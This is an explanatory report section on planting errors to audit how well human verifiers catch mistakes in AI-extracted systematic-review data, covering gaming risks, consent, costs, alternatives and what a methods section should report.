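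People can also recognise tests by pooling what they know. Companies that test online workers with gold questions have only a limited supply of them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, describes how a group of workers could exploit this by sharing what they have seen and using software to infer which questions are probably gold. They could then answer those carefully and rush the others. Checco and colleagues found the attack easy to set up and the usual countermeasures ineffective, but they did not show that workers often use it.

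An extraction audit is less exposed to verifiers sharing seeds, because each seed belongs to one field of one paper and is used only once. Sharing becomes a problem if several verifiers check the same seeded papers so that the auditor can compare them fairly. Suppose each verifier alone would catch 76% of the seeds, and the first tells the second which values were wrong. If their misses are independent, the second verifier's score rises to 94%, because they miss only the seeds that both would have missed. A message saying "watch out for trial 14" has the same effect as cheating, even if the sender means to help the review.

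A verifier who wanted a high score could also rerun the model on the papers and compare the results with the dataset. Nearly all of the 112 altered fields would differ. If the model also gave a different answer on 5% of the other fields, that would add 114 more. The verifier could check only these 226 fields, under a tenth of the dataset, and catch almost every seed while missing any error the model makes every time. The team can make this harder by withholding the model's instructions from verifiers, though a verifier with access to a chatbot could still try something similar.

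Hunting of this kind would show up as a gap between the catch rates for planted and real errors. If verifiers catch 95 of 97 seeds but only two of the eight real errors that the auditor left in place, she should suspect that they have found a shortcut for spotting seeds. With so few real errors, though, she would notice only a very large gap.

### Treating unplanted as safe

Airports give screeners instant feedback on flagged bags partly to keep them motivated, but the feedback may also mislead them. Buser and colleagues cite a warning by Schwaninger that screeners who see weapons only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no planted image in it. They give this as one reason to keep sending testers through security with real weapons. The warning includes no figures for how often this happens.

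The mistake is understandable, because real bombs are so rare that the assumption is almost always right. In extraction it would usually be wrong. Suppose the verifiers in the imaginary review flag 76% of wrong values and 1% of correct ones. If the platform announced that a flagged value wasn't planted, there would still be an 84% chance that it was a real error. With a model that gets only 1% of fields wrong, the chance would drop to about 45%, because false alarms would slightly outnumber the real errors caught. Even then, a verifier who withdrew the flag would be putting an error back into the data nearly half the time.

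So the platform shouldn't tell verifiers which flags hit a seed while they are still working. The auditor can tell them after a second person has resolved every flag. The drawback is that this delays the lesson, and the students in the capsule seem to have learned from failures they met while working. As a compromise, a team could give feedback after each batch of papers, once it has resolved the flags in that batch.

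Verifiers may also relax after finding a seed if they believe there is only one in each paper or a fixed number overall. Someone who knows that their share contains 33 seeds and has found all 33 has no further reason to worry about the test. Nobody has measured this in extraction, but the auditor can easily avoid it by not announcing how many seeds there are.

### Fake phishing emails and goodwill

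Many employers run a related test on their staff. They send fake phishing emails, which imitate scams that steal passwords, and record who clicks. People who click usually see a short lesson on how to recognise a scam.

Phishing lessons seem to achieve little. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who got a lesson after clicking on a fake email were no more resistant to later ones, and may have become more susceptible. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system over eight months. Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff.

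In both studies all the staff received fake emails but only some got the training, so the results show the effect of the lesson after a failure, not whether the tests themselves make people more alert. The students with the automated aid learned much more from their failures, perhaps because they were concentrating on a single task and the failure was part of it. A verifier reviewing their missed seeds beside the paper seems closer to the students than to an office worker who closes a web page to get back to work, but that is a guess based on the nature of the task.

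Fake phishing has also caused resentment. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus that didn't exist. About 500 people responded, then learned that they had failed a security test and would have to take more training. The company apologised after the story reached the press.

A seeded-error audit is unlikely to cause as much anger as the GoDaddy email, because a wrong sample size in a spreadsheet doesn't play on anyone's hopes. But in both cases the employer deceives its own staff, and individuals receive a failing mark on a test they never agreed to take. An auditor can avoid the second problem completely and most of the first.

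### What to tell the verifiers

The argument for full secrecy is that it measures how people normally check. An announcement may make them check more carefully, and nobody knows how large that effect is for data extraction. If a team wants to find out how carefully people checked last month's review, when nobody had mentioned audits, its only option is a secret audit, run before people hear about it.

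Keeping the seeds secret also misleads verifiers about the model. Seeds make it look less accurate than it is, so a verifier who keeps notes would reasonably report that it is getting worse, and the team might switch models for no reason. Verifiers' trust in the model could also stay low for some time afterwards, as it did for the students who saw one early wrong diagnosis.

On many reviews, the verifiers are also co-authors, and it is awkward for one colleague to falsify a dataset that another will vouch for. If the team plans to publish the audit, the verifiers also become research participants, and an ethics committee will probably ask whether they consented.

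Telling verifiers that seeds exist, but not where they are, removes most of these problems. This works best as a standing policy, in which the team tells every new verifier that any review may contain planted errors, without saying which reviews do. Verifiers then can't tell audited reviews from unaudited ones, so any extra care they take applies to both, and the detection rate describes the team's normal work. Airports and the Houston laboratory operate in much the same way. The drawback is that the team can't learn how well its verifiers would check without the policy, and a team without such a policy shouldn't assume that its verifiers check as well as those who work under one.

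A one-off announcement is harder to defend. If verifiers know that this review contains seeds and the next one won't, they have a strong reason to check carefully now and less carefully later. The team would get a high score for a level of care that doesn't last beyond the audit.

The announcement should tell verifiers that the auditor will remove every seed before the analysis, that they should treat anything suspicious as a real error, and who will see their individual results. With about 33 seeds per person, those results are too imprecise to justify a penalty. Promising to use them only for feedback gives people less reason to hunt for seeds or swap answers, but it also weakens the pressure that might make them check harder. A team that wants candid results therefore has to accept a smaller improvement in checking.

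Consent is a particular problem in a small team. If one of three verifiers refuses to take part, the audit covers only two, and the person who refuses may be the one who checks least. Asking for consent before people join the project avoids singling anyone out and lets verifiers object while the team can still give them other work.

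## Whether review teams should plant errors as routine

A review team has to decide whether a seeded-error audit is worth the trouble. The main guidance on AI in evidence synthesis doesn't call for one.

### What the guidance asks of human checking

In October 2025, four organisations that set methods for systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) published a joint position on AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) says that review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and that they remain responsible for the result.

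Most of the evidence they want concerns the tool. Authors should cite evaluations of its performance and may need to pilot it on their own material. For the people using it, the statement asks for human oversight and, where practical, a description of "any steps taken to verify AI-generated outputs". A team could meet that request by writing that one author checked all the extracted data, even if that author opened none of the papers. Cochrane's rapid review methods group also tells authors, in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, not to automate any step completely, which keeps a person in the process but doesn't test what that person catches.

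The joint position supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis). Two researchers presented the updated version in April 2026 at a session on *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* at the US National Academies, where a committee is revising standards for systematic reviews. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish validation from verification. When AI extracts data, they ask for validation, which means showing that the tool performs well enough for that particular review. When AI drafts text or translates search queries, they ask for verification, which means that a person checks the outputs. Neither category covers testing the person who does the checking, as a seeded-error audit does.

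In their template for a review's protocol, they do ask authors to state the degree of human oversight. They also advise teams to consider how much oversight a tool will get when deciding how accurate it must be. This advice is sensible, but it lets a team justify a weaker tool by promising human checks whose effect nobody has measured.

An audit would also have no pass mark, so a team that measured a detection rate of 76% couldn't look up whether that was acceptable. Thomas and Hair say the field hasn't agreed on what is good enough, and Cochrane says there is no consensus on how correct a review should be, even when only people do the work.

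Published reviews often don't describe their checks. In *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026) examined 188 reviews that disclosed AI use. In 92% of them, the review teams said they had used AI only for writing, so the sample provides little evidence about AI extraction. But 53% didn't state whether two people had extracted the data independently, and Bastounis and colleagues judged that the reviews shared too little about how people had validated the AI's output. They searched in May 2025, before the joint position appeared, so reporting may have improved since.

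### Proposals to measure oversight

Researchers outside evidence synthesis have also proposed ways to measure how well people oversee AI. The proposal closest to a seeded-error audit comes from software security. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests giving a checker items with flaws seeded by someone other than the builder, then dividing the share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses by the share of seeded flaws it misses. A ratio of 1 means that the checker fails independently of the builder. Verifiers who miss 40% of the model's real errors and 20% of seeded errors would have a ratio of 2.

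The ratio rises above 1 when the same items are hard for both. Let *b* be the chance that the model gets a field wrong and *t* the chance that the verifier misses the error. The share of fields that end up wrong is then

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

Suppose that half the fields on a form are easy and half are hard. The model gets 2% of the easy fields wrong, and the verifier misses 10% of those errors. The model gets 10% of the hard fields wrong, and the verifier misses 50% of those errors. In 2,400 fields, about 62 wrong values would remain. An auditor who planted errors evenly across the form would measure an average miss rate of 30%. Multiplying that by the model's average error rate of 6% gives an estimate of only 43 remaining errors. The estimate is too low because most of the model's errors are in the fields where the verifier is weakest.

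Ghanem presents his central claims as hypotheses, with a protocol for refuting them, and reports no trial of the ratio on human checkers. Other proposals concern companies that use AI to do AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that little data exists on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", which they rate as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that staff review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal AI agents do. That figure measures only how much staff review, so a company could raise it a hundredfold without knowing whether reviewers catch more errors.

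A study led by Gartlehner might show what human checkers add without anyone planting errors. Cochrane plans to test AI tools in roughly 15 of its review updates. According to slides on the National Academies website, the study will compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated versions of each task. If the semi-automated and fully automated versions use the same tool on the same papers, the difference in their accuracy is what the human checkers add.

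### What an audit costs

Nobody seems to have published the cost of a seeded-error audit, but the imaginary review gives a rough idea. The seeds replace values that the verifiers would have checked anyway, so the extra work for them is only the time it takes to deal with a wrong value. At a minute per seed, 100 seeds in 2,400 fields add 100 minutes. The auditor's work takes far longer:

| Task | Assumed time | Hours |
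|---|---|---|
| Extract 400 fields by hand for the error log | 1 minute each | 6.7 |
| Settle about 50 disagreements with the model | 3 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Confirm the right values of 125 candidate fields | 2 minutes each | 4.2 |
| Write 100 seeds with believable passages | 5 minutes each | 8.3 |
| Load and test the seeded file | | 2.0 |
| Verifiers deal with the seeds | 1 minute each | 1.7 |
| Recheck the 100 seeds before scoring | 2 minutes each | 3.3 |
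| Check about 140 changes to other fields | 2 minutes each | 4.7 |
| Remove the seeds and confirm the removal | | 1.0 |
| Go through the results with three verifiers | Half an hour each, for two people | 3.0 |
| Total | | 37 |

All the times except the first are guesses. The first comes from the study within six reviews, where the human-only team took a median of 125 minutes per paper for an average of about 148 fields, or a little under a minute per field.

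Thirty-seven hours may be more than the model saved. The AI-assisted team in that study saved a median of 41 minutes per paper, or about 17 seconds per field, which would come to about 11 hours for 2,400 fields. At that rate, a team that ran a full audit on every review would be slower than before it adopted AI extraction.

The audit can still save as much time as it takes if its result changes how people work. Suppose the team learns that verifiers skip fields marked "not reported", and new instructions raise the overall detection rate by ten percentage points. With 150 real errors per review, verifiers would catch 15 more. If each missed error takes 100 minutes to correct later, as assumed in the discussion of checking times, this saves 25 hours per review, and the team recovers the time spent on the audit by the end of the second review. If the model is wrong in only 1% of fields, the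 same improvement catches about 2.4 more errors per review, and the team needs ten reviews to recover that time. An audit that finds nothing to fix saves no time, although readers of the review might value the reassurance.

These sums leave out the damage that one wrong number can do to a treatment guideline and the chance that a planted error ends up in the published data. The cheaper methods avoid that second risk completely.

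### What the same hours could buy instead

The first two rows of the table contain an alternative to seeding. If someone extracts 400 random fields without seeing the model's or the verifiers' values, the team can compare all three sets of values. At the error rate in the log, the model will have got about 25 of these fields wrong. If the verifiers corrected 19 of them, their detection rate is 76%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 89%.

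That takes about nine hours, and the result describes real errors. In the full 37 hours, a team could re-extract 1,600 fields and find about 100 real errors, enough to give as narrow an interval as 100 planted errors. It would also correct the real errors it found. So when a model gets 6% of fields wrong, planting errors has no clear advantage over looking for real ones.

Seeding has an advantage when the model is more accurate. At an error rate of 1%, those 1,600 fields would contain 16 real errors, too few to judge the verifiers reliably, whereas the auditor can plant as many seeds as she likes. But she also needs real errors to copy, and logging 25 of them at that rate would take 2,500 fields, or about 42 hours of extraction. A single team can't spare that much time, so seeding makes most sense for organisations that can pool error logs across many reviews.

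Rechecking only the values that the checker has accepted takes less work. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this without planting any errors in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. In their system, one language model answered cardiology questions and another checked each claim against the European guidelines. A practising doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the system's verdicts, and the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

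A review team could copy this method, but its result is easy to misread. The checker in that study was a model, and in a single run it caught only 36% to 41% of the genuine errors. Even so, few of the claims it accepted were wrong, presumably because most claims were right to begin with. The estimate is useful for judging the finished data, but it doesn't measure what share of errors the checker catches. The interval is also wide, and on 2,300 accepted fields it would mean anything from 16 to 154 remaining errors.

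A sample of accepted values also leaves out errors that the checkers introduced. In the cardiology system, 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers came from corrections. A team should therefore sample from all the fields, including those the checkers changed.

Another option is to make people commit to a value before they see the model's. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict first no longer judges independently. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, describe a dataset built in that order to avoid automation bias. People extracted 2,507 comparisons of computing methods from published papers, GPT-4 then checked the entries against the papers, and a person settled each disagreement. This approach loses the typing time that AI extraction saves, because people still fill in every field.

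A platform could hide the model's value in a random tenth of the fields, or 240 of 2,400, and ask the verifier to extract those values from the paper. A colleague would settle any disagreement between the verifier and the model. The hidden fields would show how often the model is wrong, and the visible fields would show how often verifiers correct it. If the model was wrong in 6.25% of hidden fields and verifiers rightly corrected 4.75% of visible ones, they caught about 76% of the errors. One review would give too few errors for a useful estimate, since 15 errors in 240 fields are consistent with any model error rate from 4% to 10%. Ten reviews with similar checking would put the detection rate between about 65% and 89%. Because this method adds no false numbers, the team doesn't have to deceive verifiers or remove planted errors afterwards. Nobody appears to have tried it on data extraction.

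Teams can also run two models and send only the disagreements to a person. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026), a commentary on a system that drafts clinical guidelines, suggests using disagreement between models as a sign that one of them needs help. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistake. If two models each get 150 fields wrong and share half of those errors, they disagree on 150 fields. A person could check those in five hours but would not see the 75 shared errors.

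The evidence on shared errors conflicts. Helms Andersen and colleagues found only one identical error between ChatGPT and Elicit, which suggests that the method could catch nearly all errors. But Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that the errors of different language models become more alike as the models improve. Models can also disagree so often that the method saves little work. When Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge 906 of the checker's decisions, the two agreed on only 74%.

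The table sets out the options for the imaginary review:

| Method | Hours | What the team learns | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded-error audit with 100 seeds | 37 | Detection rate for seeds, by error type | Whether real errors are as easy to catch |
| Blind re-extraction of 400 random fields | 9 | Detection rate for about 25 real errors | How people handle rare error types |
| Independent extraction of every field | 55 | Nearly all the model's errors, and their corrections | Errors that both the person and the model make |
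| Hiding the model's value in 10% of fields | 6 | The model's error rate in this review | A precise detection rate, without many reviews |
| Second model, with a person checking disagreements | 5 | Where the models differ | Shared errors, or how well the person checks |

The third row gives the strongest argument against a full audit. With about 18 more hours of work, the team could have a person extract every field without seeing the model's answers, and would then no longer need to know how well people check those answers.

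### The case for planting errors anyway

Blind extraction takes too long for an organisation that processes tens of thousands of fields a year, and it becomes less informative as models improve. Such an organisation depends on its verifiers, and the guidance allows it to rely on their oversight without measuring it. Planted errors can show in a few weeks whether verifiers would notice if the AI's extraction got worse, before that happens. They can also test whether verifiers would catch a disastrous error that appears only once in several thousand fields, such as a reversed treatment effect.

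Planting errors routinely has drawbacks. It deceives colleagues, and the detection rate for planted errors may not match the rate for real ones. A team that runs audits may also come to care more about its score than about the data, and after a good score it may stop looking for the kinds of errors that no auditor thought to plant.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends mainly on how many fields an organisation checks and who does the checking.

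### A two-person review

Suppose two researchers have 800 fields extracted from 20 trials, and the model has made about 50 errors. One researcher would verify the data, and the other would have to run the audit, so she couldn't verify anything herself. Planting 100 errors would triple the number of wrong values. Planting 20 would be more reasonable, but if the verifier caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 58% to 92%.

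The second researcher would make better use of her time by extracting the results fields herself, without seeing the model's values. If a quarter of the fields hold results, extracting those 200 fields would take her four or five hours. Cochrane's standards already require two people to extract outcome data independently. In the imaginary error log, 60% of the model's errors were in results fields, so this step would expose most of the errors, including those most likely to change the conclusions. For guidelines, Zhang and Fu similarly recommend concentrating human checks on primary outcomes and the main effects in important trials, though they describe their proposals as untested.

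Seeds could still be useful for practice. Before starting, the verifier could check data extracted from two old papers from another project, with ten known errors that include at least a few fields wrongly left blank. In the space-capsule experiments, people who had seen the aid fail in training were much more likely to catch the next failure of the same kind. The verifier knows that the practice file is an exercise, and the pair needs no removal script because the file never enters the review's data. The pair wouldn't use the score to judge the verifier's ordinary work, since it would be weak evidence of that.

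### A large review group

Routine seeding makes the most sense for an agency that produces, say, 20 reviews a year of 2,400 fields each, with 15 verifiers and a methodologist who does none of the checking. The methodologist can plant 25 errors in each review, reusing one error log for all of them. On the assumptions above, this takes about nine hours per review, or 180 hours a year.

Planting a few errors in every review has advantages over running an occasional large audit. Twenty-five seeds add only one percentage point to the share of wrong fields, so the work stays close to normal, and verifiers have no unseeded reviews in which to relax. With 500 seeds over a year, the agency can estimate the group's detection rate to within about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more if seeds given to the same person tend to have the same outcome. A one-off audit starts to go out of date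 when the supplier updates the model. The agency may still want a larger audit when it changes platform, because comparing results before and after the change takes more seeds than a single review would hold.

The agency should also have someone extract 100 random fields from each review without seeing the AI's answers, which adds about two hours per review. In a year, this would cover 2,000 fields, with about 120 real errors at a model error rate of 6%. The methodologist could then compare the detection rates for real and planted errors, and add the real errors to the log.

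With numbers like these, the agency can test its own methods. It could show half the verifiers the supporting passage beside each value and have the other half find it in the paper. A year's 500 seeds would probably be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between the groups. The result might be more useful than the scores themselves, because the agency could use it to choose a platform for the next several years.

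The agency has to decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. Zhang and Fu propose that a team register thresholds beforehand and stop the process when a stage fails to meet them. For example, if verifiers catch fewer than half of the wrongly blank fields over three months, someone could search the papers again for every field marked "not reported". With no agreed standard, a group's own threshold will be arbitrary, but without a threshold it's easy to find reasons to ignore a poor score.

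Each verifier would see only about 33 seeds a year, too few to rank people. The methodologist can show each person the errors they missed and report only group figures to managers.

### A continuously updated review

A living systematic review keeps adding new studies as they appear, and a funder may pay someone to verify the data each month. Suppose five new trials arrive each month, with 200 data fields in total, and one verifier checks them all. The auditor plants four errors a month.

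Four seeded errors a month are enough to quickly identify a verifier who has stopped checking, but too few to measure a detection rate. A verifier who catches 80% of errors would miss all four in about one month out of 600, while one who approves everything would miss them every month. Moderate carelessness takes much longer to detect. If the true detection rate fell to 40%, the verifier would miss all four in only about one month in eight, and the auditor would need about half a year of seeds to be confident of the drop.

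Someone paid per field earns more by checking less, so the funder should pay by the hour if it can. It can also put the audits in the contract, so that checkers consent to them before the work starts.

It is harder to decide whether someone should lose their job over a bad score. Airports respond to low scores with extra training. A verifier who catches 2 of 24 seeds over six months almost certainly has a true rate below about 26%, and the funder would be right to act on that, but it should first check the misses against the papers and find out whether the verifier opened those papers. A verifier who catches 16 of 24 when a colleague elsewhere catches 20 does not deserve a penalty. Bonuses for catching seeds would be a mistake at any score, because they reward people for finding planted errors instead of the real errors that matter.

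Leaving a planted error in the data is also most dangerous in a living review, because readers may see an automatically updated result the same day. The auditor should therefore plant errors only in a separate copy of the dataset.

### What a methods section should report

Readers need enough detail to judge what a detection rate covers. For the imaginary review, a sufficient account might read:

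> Three authors verified 2,400 fields that a language model (name, version and date) had extracted from 60 trials. A colleague who did not verify any fields planted 100 errors, matching the types and proportions of 25 errors the model had made on ten other trials. The verifiers knew that the data might contain planted errors, but not how many or where. They detected 74 of 97 valid planted errors (76%, 95% interval 67% to 84%) and corrected 61. They also caught five of eight known errors by the model and changed about 1% of correct values. The supplement gives the counts for each error type. We restored all 112 altered fields before the analysis and confirmed this with a script.

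Each detail affects how to read the 76%. Without the types and proportions, a reader can't tell whether the auditor planted only easy errors. The reader also needs to know what the verifiers were told, because an announcement may have made them more careful. The five of eight is weak evidence, but it is the account's only figure on known errors by the model. If the audit led the team to recheck some fields, the account should say so and give the numbers from before the recheck.

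The audit also belongs in the protocol, in the part of Thomas and Hair's template that covers the degree of human oversight. Recording it there, along with the threshold and the planned response, prevents the team from quietly dropping an audit with embarrassing results.

Teams that don't plant errors can still report details of their checking. Bastounis and colleagues had one researcher extract everything and four others verify it. They reported that 45 of the 188 reviews needed discussion, named the kinds of item that caused the most disagreement, and posted the extractor's and verifiers' sheets online. These figures don't show how many errors the verifiers missed. But if a review team posts the model's original values beside the verified ones, anyone with the papers can extract a sample blind and work out the detection rate.
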